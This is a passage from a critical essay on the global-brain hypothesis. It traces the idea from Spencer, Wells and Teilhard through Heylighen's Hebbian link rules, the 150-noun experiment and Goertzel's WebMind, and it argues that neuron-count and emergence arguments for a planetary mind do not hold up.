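# The Global-Brain Hypothesis: Could a Superintelligence Without a Body Emerge from the Internet?

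## What the global-brain hypothesis claims and where it came from

The global-brain hypothesis is the claim that the planet's people, together with the computers and networks that connect them, are becoming a single thinking system that could surpass any human mind. On this view, the internet does for humanity roughly what nerves do for an animal. The idea's most persistent advocate is Francis Heylighen, who works at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in complex systems. In Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000), he defined the global brain as the "emerging intelligent network formed by all people on this planet", along with their computers and communication links. He wrote that this network processes information, makes decisions, solves problems, learns new connections and discovers new ideas, and that no person, organisation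 or computer controls it.

A more formal definition of his, in the online library organism.earth, applies the term to the distributed intelligence that emerges from all those people and machines. This definition assumes the disputed claim that an intelligence of its own emerges from the network. Nobody doubts that the network of people and computers exists, so it is safer to use "global brain" for the network and argue separately about what it can do.

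### Four claims under one name

Writers on the global brain tend to run four claims together:

1. The network solves problems better than its members do.
2. The network is superintelligent, or will be.
3. The network is a single agent, with goals of its own on which it acts.
4. The network has experiences.

None of these follows from the one above it. A market gathers information about supply and demand that no single trader has, but few people conclude that it wants anything or suffers in a crash.

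Nearly every proponent holds that the network solves problems better than its members. This is a claim about collective intelligence, which Heylighen's *Collective Thinking* (2026) defines as a group's capacity to develop better solutions, insights or designs than its members could produce separately. His examples include ant colonies, markets and Wikipedia. He also grants that groups can be less intelligent than their members, for instance when they settle too early on a bad idea or defer to authority. So even the most modest claim depends on how people interact, and connecting them does not guarantee a good result.

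A group can beat its members at finding routes or compiling an encyclopaedia and still fall far short of superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. In the FAQ on Principia Cybernetica Web, Heylighen expected the network to function at a much higher level of intelligence than its human components. He likened its arrival to the singularity, the mathematician Vernor Vinge's name for a point beyond which past human development is no longer a guide. CLEA, the Brussels research centre to which Heylighen belongs, lists among his publications a 2014 chapter on the road to a "Global Superintelligence".

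Proponents disagree about whether the global brain would have its own agency. The American mathematician Ben Goertzel, in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence*, an essay from around 1996, expected a "largely autonomous" system. Heylighen, in his FAQ for Principia Cybernetica Web, flatly denies that the global brain is an autonomous entity. He writes that its goals are those of the public, just as the market's goal is to satisfy demand, and that it would cease to exist if people stopped using the network. Yet he also describes global society as a superorganism, a whole that is made up of organisms and acts as one. These two positions are in tension, because a thing that acts as one would seem to need some aims beyond the combined wishes of its members. The philosopher Susan Schneider (2026), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, argues that AI systems will link people and devices into one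 or more networks that evolve goals and behave like agents.

The claim about experiences has the fewest clear defenders. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, made it most openly when he wrote of a "super-consciousness" enclosing the Earth. In 2000, Heylighen defined a feeling as a goal-seeking system's reaction to whatever helps or hinders it. He concluded that the global brain would have emotions, since a new virus sets millions of people searching and talking at once. His more concrete example was the grief that millions of people felt when Princess Diana died. But their grief does not by itself show that the network grieves. Defining feelings by their function also leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be the system that reacts, which philosophers call phenomenal experience or consciousness.

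### Three readings of "without bodies"

The idea of a superintelligence without a body is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the mind has no single, bounded body. Heylighen reads it this way in Principia Cybernetica Web's FAQ, where all people, together with their tools, buildings and cars, form the "body" of the superorganism. Such a mind could use billions of bodies and would not survive without them.

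"Without a body" may also mean that the mind runs on machines alone. Goertzel based his forecast on his psynet model, a theory of mind as abstract pattern that he described as "not tied to humans, or tied to bodies of any kind". In the first phase of his scenario, the Web mind exists separately from human beings, who interact with it through screens and headsets.

Alternatively, human minds might leave their bodies and join the network. Heylighen's FAQ describes "uploading", the transfer of a mind's contents into a computer in the network, where they would survive the body's decay. He saw no theoretical obstacle, though he conceded that nobody yet knew the "mental code" that one would have to copy.

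On all of these readings the mind still needs hardware, but they differ on whether that hardware includes living human bodies. This makes a large difference to the arguments. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires a body with its own needs would object to a mind that runs only on servers, but may not object to one that emerges from a network of eight billion people who eat, sleep and get hurt.

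### Society as an organism

The hypothesis is much older than the internet. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain* (2011), Heylighen groups its precursors into three traditions he calls organicism, encyclopedism and emergentism.

Organicists compare society with a living body. Factories extract energy and building blocks from raw materials, like a gut, and roads and railways carry the products, like blood vessels. The comparison goes back at least to Aristotle, and the British philosopher Herbert Spencer developed it at length in his *Principles of Sociology* (1876–1896). He observed that societies, like organisms, grow, become more complex as they grow, and outlive their individual units, while their parts become more dependent on one another.

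Spencer stopped short of attributing a mind to society, and his reason is still a good one. In an animal, one part specialises in feeling and thinking and the rest becomes insensitive. The members of a society are separate beings who do not specialise in this way, so consciousness stays diffused through the whole. Heylighen remarks that Spencer found nothing brain-like in society because he lacked the concept of a global information network. This answers only half of Spencer's point, because a network connects people who were separate but does not make any of them insensitive.

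Later organicists could draw on more technology. The systems theorist Joël de Rosnay proposed a "macroscope", a way to view the flows of matter, energy and information through the whole planet, and called the resulting organism the cybiont. The biologist Gregory Stock, in *Metaman* (1993), compared the growth of railways and communication lines to that of arteries and nerves. They contributed the idea of the superorganism whose brain the network is supposed to be.

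Heylighen explains why the organicist tradition has a poor reputation among sociologists. In ancient Rome, the consul Menenius Agrippa calmed rebellious plebeians by telling them that hands should not revolt against the other organs. Marxists have since objected that comparing society to a body hides conflict and protects whoever is in charge, while defenders of free markets see the comparison as an excuse for totalitarian rule. Heylighen accepts much of this criticism, writing that organicists tend to overlook competition and to describe society as it is rather than as it might be.

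### A store of all knowledge

The second tradition began with libraries. The French Encyclopedists of the eighteenth century tried to collect the useful knowledge of their time in one work, but by the end of the nineteenth century there was too much to fit in any set of volumes. Paul Otlet, the Belgian founder of what is now information science, therefore designed a system of documents connected by links. In 1935 he imagined machinery that would record everything in the universe from a distance as it happened, so that anyone could sit in an armchair and call up a passage on their own screen.

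At about the same time, the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain". In his 1938 book of that name, he described a permanent world encyclopaedia, with a large staff always working on its index, that would give everyone access to "a complete planetary memory". He hoped it would bring world peace, among other things.

Otlet and Wells could only guess at the technology, and they thought of microfilm and the telephone. Tim Berners-Lee supplied a workable version in 1991 with the World Wide Web, which combined a simple format for linked documents with a universal scheme of addresses. Wikipedia followed in 2001. Heylighen says it approaches the world memory that Otlet and Wells had in mind, but judges it "still far from an active, autonomous" global brain. An encyclopaedia stores what people have worked out, but its writers and readers still do the thinking. The encyclopedist tradition contributed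 the idea of a world memory to the hypothesis, along with the hope that shared knowledge would dissolve conflict. Heylighen thinks the tradition's writers relied too much on rational planning and underrated how hard it is to unify knowledge that keeps changing and depends on context.

### A higher level of consciousness

The claim about experiences comes from the third tradition. Teilhard held that complexity and consciousness grow together as evolution proceeds, and that the number of connections between parts indicates both. By this measure, the human brain, with its billions of linked neurons, was the most conscious thing so far. He expected the next step to happen between brains. In a 1947 passage that opens Nonzero's *Artificial Intelligence and the Noosphere*, he described "an envelope of thinking substance" forming around the planet above the layer of living things, and called it the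 noosphere. The Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works were published only after his death in 1955.

The philosopher Clément Vidal (2021) calls the global brain "almost synonymous with the noosphere", and several present-day authors use the terms interchangeably. But the terms have different associations. Teilhard believed humanity would reach spiritual union in the noosphere, whereas an engineer can work on a global brain without any view on that.

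Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, coined the phrase "global brain" in a 1982 book. Russell used systems theory to compare society with an organism, then turned to society's mental development, which he hoped meditation and similar practices would advance. Heylighen criticises this whole line of thought. He writes that its proponents seem to assume that people need only communicate more, or become more conscious, for a global brain to emerge "miraculously". They do not explain precisely how and why a new level of organisation should appear.

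His own remedy was to borrow a mechanism from Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist. Turchin wrote *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977) as a tribute to Teilhard, and its central concept is the metasystem transition. In the definition that organism.earth quotes, multiple systems become integrated so that a new level of control emerges above them. Single cells went through such a transition when they formed multicellular organisms, and Turchin predicted that humans would go through another, forming a "super-being" whose members communicate through directly connected nervous systems.

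The concept helps explain what would have to happen for a global brain to emerge, but it also raises a difficulty. Biologists who study such transitions find them rare, because a cooperating group needs ways to stop free riders, members who take the benefits and contribute nothing. Heylighen, the leading advocate of the hypothesis, therefore concludes that humanity "cannot as yet be viewed as a superorganism". This is a considerable concession, and a reader of his more enthusiastic pages could easily miss it.

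### From metaphor to the internet

The Web gave all three traditions something to work on. In 1995 the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress and Cathleen Barczys applied Russell's vision to the internet, arguing that a system jumps to a new level of organisation once it has enough parts communicating fast enough. A year later Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen published *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, subtitled "From Metaphor to Model". They went beyond Russell's description of a global brain by proposing to build one, with algorithms that would strengthen the Web's well-used links, much as a brain is thought to strengthen well-used synapses.

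Goertzel wanted to build one too, and his plan was more radical. He divided the history of the internet into phases, starting with e-mail and file transfer, followed by the Web and then an "Active Web" full of small programs and software agents. In the next phase, those programs would form a self-organising pattern with memory and thought that nobody had programmed into any of the parts. Goertzel distinguished clever programs running on the Web from a Web that is itself a mind. He argued that a mind needs the right organisation as well as clever parts, just as a working cortex needs more than a random heap of brain tissue.

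In 1996 he and Heylighen founded the Global Brain Group, which most of the active researchers joined, including Turchin, de Rosnay, Stock, Russell and Mayer-Kress. The group worked mainly through a mailing list and held its first workshop in 2001. The Global Brain Institute followed in 2012, with Heylighen as its director. According to PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain* (2019), its task was to study self-organisation and the forms of distributed intelligence that emerge from the internet. According to CLEA, a donation from the investor Yuri Milner's foundation funded the institute. The field was always small, and the same few people appear in the group, on the mailing list and in the historical review, so their agreement is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

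### What proponents predicted

Goertzel was the one who gave dates. He expected the Web to mature over "the next couple decades" into a largely autonomous, globally distributed intelligence, with the new phase beginning "within a matter of years". In a later phase, he expected the Web mind to draw in most human beings, if not all. He reasoned that no single computer of the time had the power to support human-level intelligence, but that all the computers on the Web together did, so the Web would solve AI's problem of scale at once. But he acknowledged that nobody had demonstrated the psynet model, his guide to organising that power, in any specific and definitive way.

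By around 2016, two decades after 1996, no autonomous Web mind had appeared. The breakthrough that the public noticed came in 2022 with ChatGPT, which is one company's program, not a pattern that arose across the world's web pages. Goertzel had allowed for powerful individual AI systems on the Web, but he had expected the Web mind to come first.

Heylighen was more careful and set no year. In 2000 he wrote on Principia Cybernetica Web that all the necessary technologies except direct links between brain and computer already existed, at least as prototypes, and still had to be integrated. But he thought something like a global brain would "necessarily evolve" whether people wanted it or not, since those who took part would gain such an advantage that the rest would have to imitate them. This forecast is hard to refute because it has no date and no clear test, and for the same reason the network's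 growth is only weak evidence for it.

His social predictions were easier to check. He expected the network to make global consensus easier to reach and to make it harder for authoritarian regimes to plan suppression or war. He also thought the network was very unlikely to split into rivals. He argued that the Cold War had shown that two blocs do not stay level for long, and that the less successful one must eventually open up to the other. In a 2007 paper he added that the basic values behind different political and ethical systems are effectively universal. The political analyst David Ronfeldt (2025), in *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, replies that the spread of global communication has had "quite the contrary" effect and says that disagreement over which values are universal has grown, particularly as China has become more powerful. He now thinks it more likely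 that separate, competing superorganisms will exist far into the future. If he is right, even people who accept the rest of the hypothesis may be wrong to speak of a single global brain.

### Heylighen's view since 2024

Heylighen still holds the hypothesis, but his vocabulary and emphasis have shifted. In *The Third Story of the Universe*, Heylighen, Beigi and Vidal (2024) prefer the word "noosphere", which they use for a planetary superorganism made up of humanity, its technology and the ecosystem. In 2000, Heylighen still regarded the ecosystem as largely independent of the superorganism. The aim has also changed. The paper is part forecast and part call to action, offering a worldview meant to give people meaning and invite them to work towards further integration.

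The outlook has also darkened since 2000, when the global brain was expected to save people from information overload. Heylighen and colleagues now describe a public worn down by notifications, in which simplified, emotional and false information spreads more easily than the truth. They see this as a reason for better integration, though a critic could see it as evidence that the existing network performs poorly.

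Heylighen's latest test of the idea took place at the Noosphere Lab, a public event in Brussels, where about thirty people edited a shared online document at the same time, anonymously and without a leader. One session had an hour to produce a story from nothing and another to produce a discussion paper. The organisers wanted to see whether stigmergy, which is coordination through traces in a shared medium that prompt further work by others, would work at that speed. For example, a termite drops mud where it finds mud, and an editor mends a paragraph that someone else began. Heylighen reports that the discussion paper went more easily, since people could split it into sections, and that repetition and gaps remained. He calls his lessons provisional. The report contains no comparison with what the same people would have written alone, so it illustrates how a group can coordinate but doesn't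 show that the group outperformed its members.

Heylighen's position on feeling has shifted further. In his August 2026 paper *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, he argues that large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have no goals of their own and cannot suffer. He maintains that values originate in living systems that must constantly rebuild themselves or die, and that feeling requires that kind of bodily vulnerability. He is writing there about language models, and he does not withdraw what he wrote about the global brain. But in 2000 he counted a system as having emotions if it pursued goals and reacted to what helped or hindered it. By the newer standard, the network would also have to be fragile in its own right and work to keep itself alive. In 2000 he gave no reason to think that it does, and he compared it to a market that people could simply stop using.

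## How the web was supposed to learn like a brain

A global brain would have to learn, but in the 1990s this was a weak point of the hypothesis. In Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain*, Heylighen complained that none of the proposals he had read explained precisely how an intelligent network would learn, think, solve problems and discover new concepts. He and Johan Bollen tried to supply a mechanism taken from the study of the brain.

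The psychologist Donald Hebb proposed in 1949 that when one neuron repeatedly helps make another fire, the connection between them grows stronger. Ideas that often occur together become associated in this way, so one brings up the other. Each connection changes with the activity of the two neurons it joins, so no central controller has to decide which connections matter.

In *The World-Wide Web as a Super-Brain*, Heylighen and Bollen (1996) applied the same rule to hyperlinks. A page corresponds to a concept, a link to a connection between neurons, and a reader's clicks to the activity that passes along it. Under this rule, links grow stronger when many people follow them and weaker when few do. At the time, however, the web's structure changed only when somebody edited a page. In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) concluded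 that the web "evolves, but does not adapt". A neural network acts on what it has stored, registers the effect and corrects itself, but they found no such loop in the web.

### Three rules for links

Bollen and Heylighen gave every possible link a numerical strength and changed it by three rules:

- **Frequency:** when a reader goes from A to B, the link from A to B gains 1.
- **Transitivity:** when a reader goes from A to B and then to C, the link from A to C gains 0.5, even if no reader can see that link yet.
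- **Symmetry:** when a reader goes from A to B, the link from B back to A gains 0.3.

Transitivity and symmetry create new links, and frequency then selects among them. Some will be poor. For example, a reader who goes from "cat" to "mouse" to "cheese" creates a dubious link from "cat" to "cheese", which should stay weak because nobody clicks on it. The researchers acknowledge that the sizes of the two smaller bonuses are largely arbitrary.

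A small example with invented numbers shows how the rules shorten a path. Suppose a website has four pages, Dogs, Pets, Vets and Vaccines. Its author has linked them in that order, and each link has a strength of 1. All other possible links start at 0, and readers see a link only if its strength is at least 1. Five dog owners then visit one after another, all starting at Dogs and wanting to reach Vaccines.

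| Visit | Path taken | Dogs → Pets | Dogs → Vets | Dogs → Vaccines | Vaccines → Vets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Dogs, Pets, Vets, Vaccines | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | Dogs, Pets, Vets, Vaccines | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 3 | Dogs, Vets, Vaccines | 3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 4 | Dogs, Vets, Vaccines | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | Dogs, Vaccines | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.2 |

After two visits, transitivity has made the link from Dogs to Vets visible, and the next two readers use it. Their visits build up a link from Dogs to Vaccines, so the fifth reader needs one click where the first needed three. The rules use only a reader's last two clicks, but applied repeatedly they can reduce a path of any length to a single link. Symmetry has also produced a link from Vaccines back to Vets that the author never wrote.

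The bonuses only add to the numbers in the table, so a link can fade only when others overtake it. The rules also count every click, whether or not the reader found the page useful. If the Vaccines page were ten years out of date, five dog owners misled by it would still have strengthened the route to it as much as satisfied readers would.

### The experiment with 150 nouns

Bollen and Heylighen tried the rules on a web of 150 pages, each standing for a common English noun. According to Principia Cybernetica Web, they ran the experiment twice in 1995, for a few weeks each time. A visitor saw a word at the top of the page and, below it, the ten words to which it had the strongest links. The visitor chose the one most closely associated with the word at the top and went to that word's page, where the task repeated. Another link showed the next ten words. All link strengths started at small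 random values. The first run used the frequency and transitivity rules, and the second added symmetry.

The volunteers came from newsgroups and mailing lists. The abstract of the 1996 paper gives their number as "several thousands", but the text gives about 1,200, or some 600 per run. The lower figure is an estimate based on server logs, which showed about ten clicks per session, and on the assumption that most people came once, as Bollen and Heylighen explain in *A connectionist system to restructure hypertext networks into valid user models*.

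Both networks were fairly well organised after about 2,500 clicks, although there were some 22,500 possible links. Their links then became more stable, partly because a fixed bonus makes less difference once the totals are large. At the start, the page for "mind" offered "table", "order", "figure" and "party" as its top links. After 600 clicks across the whole network, it offered "thought", "idea", "research" and "problem", though "light" and "law" were still on the list. After 4,200 clicks, "light" and "law" were gone, and "knowledge", "view" and "education" had appeared below "thought" and "idea".

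The researchers also looked for groups of densely linked words. In the second run they found nine, including one of time words ("century", "evening", "week") and one consisting of "authority", "control", "power" and "influence". Nobody designed these groups, since the rules operate on single links and contain nothing about groups. The computer also did more than count readers' choices, because at least six of the 20 strongest links had received their first bonuses from transitivity or symmetry before readers began to choose them.

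The network could have reflected only which words happened to be near the top of a list, rather than what its users thought. People tend to pick from the top, and for any given list only about a quarter of visitors asked for more words, so a link with a lucky start could keep its lead. Bollen and Heylighen checked this by comparing the two runs, which had different random starts and different visitors. The clusters overlapped by 76 per cent, and the correlation between the two sets of link strengths was 0.58. Bollen and Heylighen did not regard the comparison as conclusive. A correlation of that size suggests that people's shared associations strongly influenced the links, but chance could also have had a large effect.

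They also ran into what they called an attractor effect. Words with many incoming links drew more visitors, which strengthened those links further. In the first run, almost all paths ended in one cluster of closely related words, and the words outside it had little chance to develop links. Symmetry eased the problem by creating links that led back out.

Nobody had measured the visitors' own associations, so there was nothing independent to compare the result with. Bollen and Heylighen therefore wrote a program that browsed the network in place of people, guided by a known table of associations. They let it train 20 fresh networks for 3,000 clicks each. The networks correlated with one another at 0.79 on average, and with the program's table at 0.82. However, the table came from the two networks that the human visitors had trained. Bollen and Heylighen acknowledged that this looked circular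 but replied that any well-structured table would have served, since they only wanted to know whether the rules could recover it. The simulation does show that the rules can recover a structure that guides someone's clicks, but not that they captured what the volunteers had in mind. Neither paper tested whether people found things faster on a web that had adapted to them.

### Spreading activation as a form of thought

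To search a store of associations, Heylighen and Bollen chose spreading activation, a method that researchers already used in models of memory and in document retrieval. It first gives some nodes a starting value, called activation. Each node then passes activation along its links. The amount a node receives is the sum, over all its incoming links, of the sender's activation times the link's strength. The process repeats until a good answer emerges or the activation becomes too weak.

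Their example is a dog that keeps licking a mirror. Its owner searches for "dog", "licking" and "mirror". A keyword search will miss a document about animals that like to touch glass, because the document contains none of those words. In an associative network, "dog" leads to "animal", "licking" to "touching" and "mirror" to "glass". If each keyword starts at 1 and every link has an invented strength of 0.5, then "animal", "touching" and "glass" each receive 0.5. The document about animals touching glass, which is linked from all three, scores 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 and ranks above a document linked only from "animal", which scores 0.25.

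Principia Cybernetica Web's *Finding words through spreading activation* describes a small-scale use of this method on the network of 150 nouns. For the whole web, the researchers imagined software agents that would travel from page to page. At a fork, an agent would split into copies that shared its activation, and copies that met on the same page would combine theirs. A limited supply of activation would stop the agents from multiplying like a virus. Heylighen and Bollen considered these agents "wholly analogous to thoughts" spreading through a brain.

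This seems too generous, because the agents find documents that somebody has already written, which is closer to remembering than to thinking. Heylighen and Bollen also imagined a further stage, in which the web would discover rules that nobody had entered. It might find, for instance, that most of the recorded dogs that licked mirrors had the same nervous disease, and infer that the licking was a symptom. They listed several existing techniques for this, such as statistical analysis and genetic algorithms, but conceded that nobody had yet integrated them.

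### From stigmergy to challenges

The link rules work by stigmergy, since each reader leaves a trace that guides the next. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* describes one form, quantitative stigmergy, which ranks options that already exist. Ants that find food leave a scent on the trail, which more ants then follow and strengthen. Heylighen sees the same process in Google's PageRank, an algorithm that rates a page by the links that lead to it directly or indirectly. People who find a good page link to it from their own, which makes it easier for others to find. The rules that he and Bollen devised would have learned from everyone who reads, whereas PageRank, as he describes it, learns from the people who write links.

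Qualitative stigmergy creates something new, as when wasps add cells to a half-built nest. Heylighen's main human example is Wikipedia. One person writes a few sentences on a subject, a later reader fills a gap, and another corrects a date. If two editors keep reversing each other's changes, a third may propose wording that both can accept. The site stores old versions, so anyone can undo a bad edit. A few dozen people who have never met can produce a decent article this way, because each can see from the unfinished text what to do next.

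Heylighen says they manage this without hierarchical control or direct communication. This describes many individual edits well, but it idealises Wikipedia as a whole, where editors argue on discussion pages and administrators can lock an article or block a vandal. Stigmergy explains how strangers can build on one another's work, but vandalism also leaves a trace in the shared medium, so improvement depends on people who can recognise a better sentence and care enough to keep it.

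Heylighen later generalised the idea at the Global Brain Institute. *Challenge Propagation* extends spreading activation from neurons to interacting agents, which pass on "challenges". He defines a challenge as any phenomenon that elicits action from an agent. In his summary of the model in PESA Agora, people and devices form a network of weighted links, and problems, opportunities and questions travel along them. If a woman with a leaking roof asks a neighbour, who passes the question on to a roofer, the challenge has moved along two links. A link gets stronger when the agents benefit from what came through it.

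This repairs the fault in the four-page example. The 1996 rules rewarded clicks, but the new model rewards benefits, so a link that brings only spam should gain no strength. In a simulation, a programmer can write the benefit in as a number. Outside a simulation, somebody has to measure it, which is much harder. People may enjoy a false rumour, and may not find out for years whether a piece of advice was good. Heylighen's group was still developing the simulation when he wrote the summary, so the model was then a proposal about how collective intelligence could arise, not yet evidence that it does.

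### Goertzel's WebMind

Heylighen and Bollen wanted the web to absorb what its users know, while Goertzel wanted it to do more of the thinking itself. He called his design WebMind and built it from "magicians", his term for small processes that can transform, create and destroy one another. Some magicians stand for web pages and others for patterns among pages, so a page becomes an active program that looks for its own place in the network.

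WebMind would leave human-made links unchanged and add weighted "pattern links" wherever it detected a meaningful relation. A new page would move around until it settled among pages with similar content, which Goertzel compares to perception. It would then send activation to its neighbours, and pages with high activation would search for more links. The network would also have to be organised in two ways at once, which Goertzel calls a dual network and considers essential to a mind. Associative links would connect related items, as in memory, while a hierarchy would build patterns out of simpler ones, as he says the visual cortex builds shapes out of lines and scenes out of shapes.

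The link rules do nothing without readers, whose choices are their only source of knowledge. WebMind needs people to write pages, but it finds the relations among them by itself. That makes it the better candidate for a mind that runs on machines alone, but it had less evidence behind it. Goertzel promised a public prototype for mid-1997, and his essay reports no results. He says the design proves that a web system can show "true intelligence", but only by the criteria of his own psynet model.

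### Conferences as binding events

A brain also has to combine what its parts have worked out separately. One part of the visual system analyses what an object is and another where it is. The binding problem is the question of how the brain combines the two. Many neuroscientists suspect that synchronised firing, at around 40 cycles per second, plays a part. In 2003 Das, Mayer-Kress and colleagues suggested in *Conferences with Internet Web-Casting as Binding Events in a Global Brain* that conferences play the same role in a global brain, because many people concentrate on one topic for a few days and webcasts extend the event to everyone else.

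Their data covered March 2002 to February 2003 and came from the server that held conference recordings for Complexity Digest, a weekly electronic newsletter. For some conferences, accesses fell to less than half their peak within a week and to less than a tenth after about five weeks. Short video clips were far more popular than full-length audio, with 192 accesses against 28 for one speaker and 477 against 45 for another. The researchers compared one of their curves with a plot of nerve cells firing after a stimulus, took the similarity as support for the metaphor, and concluded that binding in the global brain takes a few weeks.

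The figures don't support this. They show how fast people lose interest in a recording, and the readership of a newspaper article would fall in much the same way. To demonstrate binding, the researchers would have had to show that a conference brought together previously separate pieces of knowledge, and access counts don't measure that.

### What was built, and for whom

Nobody applied the link rules to the web as a whole, as Heylighen acknowledged about a decade after the experiment. Similar methods did spread within particular services. In his historical review, Heylighen points to personal recommendations and collaborative filtering, which suggests to one user what others with similar tastes have chosen.

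Search engines and recommender systems do learn from use, and to that extent Heylighen and Bollen were right about where the web was going. But a learning rule needs a measure of success, and whoever runs the system chooses it. They wanted to help readers find good documents, and since a click is weak evidence of quality, they suggested giving a link its bonus only if the reader stayed on the page long enough. A company that sells advertising also has a reason to reward long visits, even when they don't benefit the reader. The Hebbian analogy doesn't determine whether the mechanism serves the reader, the company or an advertiser.

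They did answer one worry, that popular links would crowd out original ones. They argued that a link competes only with others on the same page, and that readers of a specialised page are likely to know the subject and follow specialised links. Their experiment makes this argument less reassuring, because visitors to the noun network drifted from the outlying words into one dominant cluster, though choosing associations for single words is a different task from looking something up.

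The AI researcher Mark Humphrys, quoted in Explain that Stuff, dismissed simple comparisons between the internet and the brain as "vague and unconvincing analogies". The work on links at least makes the comparison more specific. Both systems store knowledge across many nodes, much of it in the pattern of connections. In both, local changes can produce an order that no one planned, as happened with the 150 nouns.

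Unlike a brain, the web has no common signal to guide its learning toward a shared goal. In a brain, chemical signals such as dopamine reach many regions at once and influence which connections change, and all of those regions depend on the survival of the same animal. On the web, one site's success may be another's loss, and owners can improve their site's position by faking links and clicks, which has no equivalent among neurons.

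Divided ownership also makes the rules harder to apply. For transitivity to work across the web, the server that holds Vets would have to report each visit to the server that holds Dogs, which could then add a link that bypasses Pets. Bollen and Heylighen treated this mainly as a technical problem that browsers could solve by passing on one more address. But if a different company owned Pets, it would lose visitors to every such shortcut.

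## Whether connecting enough parts produces new qualities

The link rules and the model of challenges each offered a mechanism by which a network might learn. An older and more popular argument for a global brain relies on scale instead:

1. In a brain, billions of fairly simple cells, none of which thinks, produce a mind because they are numerous and richly connected.
2. The planet's network of people and computers is approaching the same number of parts and the same density of connections.
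3. So a mind will appear in that network too.

The weak point is the claim that brains have minds because they consist of many connected cells. Brains do have both minds and many connected cells, but it takes a further argument to show that number and connections are enough to produce a mind. Nobody expects a human liver to think, although it contains well over a hundred billion cells that exchange chemical signals with their neighbours.

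### Ten billion neurons, ten billion people

Teilhard presented the joint growth of complexity and consciousness as a law of nature. Even if he was right about animals, his cases can't show whether connections would have the same effect in a network with a different history, because they are all nervous systems that natural selection shaped to keep a body alive. The law also doesn't specify how much complexity is enough.

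Russell and Mayer-Kress estimated that the human brain has about ten billion neurons and observed that the Earth would soon have nearly ten billion people. Mayer-Kress thought of the jump to a new level of organisation as a phase transition, an abrupt change of state such as water freezing, and he expected the internet to make communication fast enough for it to happen.

The two figures matched only because the neuron count was an outdated estimate. In his historical review, Heylighen dismissed the numerical argument as "a coarse analogy" and pointed out that the consensus had moved to 100 billion neurons. That figure was too high. In 2009 the neuroscientists Frederico Azevedo, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and their colleagues turned four donated brains into a liquid suspension, counted the cell nuclei in samples, and found an average of about 86 billion neurons. The world has a little over eight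 billion people, and in 2024 the United Nations projected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the 2080s. If the threshold is 86 billion people, humanity is not going to reach it. Proponents could add phones, servers and sensors to the total, but they would then be counting each device, even a connected light bulb, as equal to a person.

Mayer-Kress knew Heylighen's objection from an early version of the review but kept the comparison. In *Time-Scales, Meaning, and Availability of Information in a Global Brain*, Gershenson, Mayer-Kress and colleagues (2003) replied that a single order of magnitude matters little in discussions of universality, the tendency of very different systems to change in similar ways. They added that faster communication could reduce the number of parts required.

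Universality in physics means that different systems, such as a fluid and a magnet, can behave alike near their critical points. But those points occur at quite different temperatures, and nobody can calculate one temperature from the other. So even if brains and societies did change in the same way, that would be no reason to apply the figure of ten billion to both.

The point about speed weakens the researchers' argument. By their own figures, groups of neurons bind information within tens to hundreds of milliseconds, while a population's shared interest in a topic lasts days to weeks. A week is about six million times as long as a tenth of a second. If speed can make up for a shortage of parts, a slower system should need more parts. The researchers say that time-scales have to be adapted to the context, but give no rule for doing so.

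They also mention that an ant colony has around ten billion neurons in total and shows a form of intelligence. The parts in this example are neurons, but in the global brain they are people. If we count neurons instead, a single human is past the threshold, and humanity as a whole has some 7 × 10²⁰ neurons. The threshold depends too heavily on the choice of unit to support a prediction.

### The cerebellum, the worm and the film actors

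Gershenson and colleagues also replied that many neurons contribute nothing to intelligence. This is largely true, and it weakens the argument more than the wrong total did.

Of the 86 billion neurons in the 2009 count, about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which sits at the back of the head and mainly helps to coordinate movement. The cerebral cortex, which perception, planning and speech depend on, has about 16 billion. Yet people can live and be conscious without a cerebellum. In 2014 doctors in China described a 24-year-old woman born without one. She walked unsteadily and slurred her words a little, but she could tell her doctors about her dizziness and nausea. By contrast, widespread damage to the cortex and its connections often leaves patients with no sign of awareness.

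The cerebellum contains four fifths of the brain's neurons but seems to add little to consciousness, although it improves movement and probably assists some kinds of thinking. This is probably because of how its neurons are arranged. The cerebellum consists of many similar circuits that work side by side with few connections between them, while regions of the cortex constantly send signals back and forth. This difference is very important in integrated information theory. The number of neurons alone doesn't seem to determine intelligence either. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human, but nearly 98 per cent of them are in its cerebellum.

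A defender of the argument could exclude the cerebellum and set the threshold at the cortex's 16 billion neurons, which is closer to the number of people. But the reason to exclude the cerebellum is that its neurons are organised in the wrong way. If organisation determines which neurons count, the defender also has to show that the internet is organised like the cortex.

The average number of connections per part also fails to predict whether a network will have new qualities. In *Random graphs as models of networks*, the physicist Mark Newman lists a roundworm's nervous system, with 282 neurons averaging 14 connections each, and a network of 449,913 film actors averaging 113 links each, where a link joins any two actors who have appeared in the same film. The actor network is larger and has more links per member, but the worm's network is the one that enables an animal to find food. A connection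 between two neurons carries signals that affect what the second one does, while a link between two actors records only that they once worked on the same film.

### Weak and strong emergence

Proponents say that a global mind will "emerge", a word that covers two claims of very different strength. The philosopher David Chalmers distinguishes them in *Varieties of Emergence*. A higher-level phenomenon, such as a mind, arises from a lower-level domain, such as brain cells. It is strongly emergent if truths about it are "not deducible even in principle from truths in the low-level domain", and weakly emergent if those truths are merely unexpected given the principles that govern that domain. Chalmers kept the distinction, with minor rewording, in a 2006 essay.

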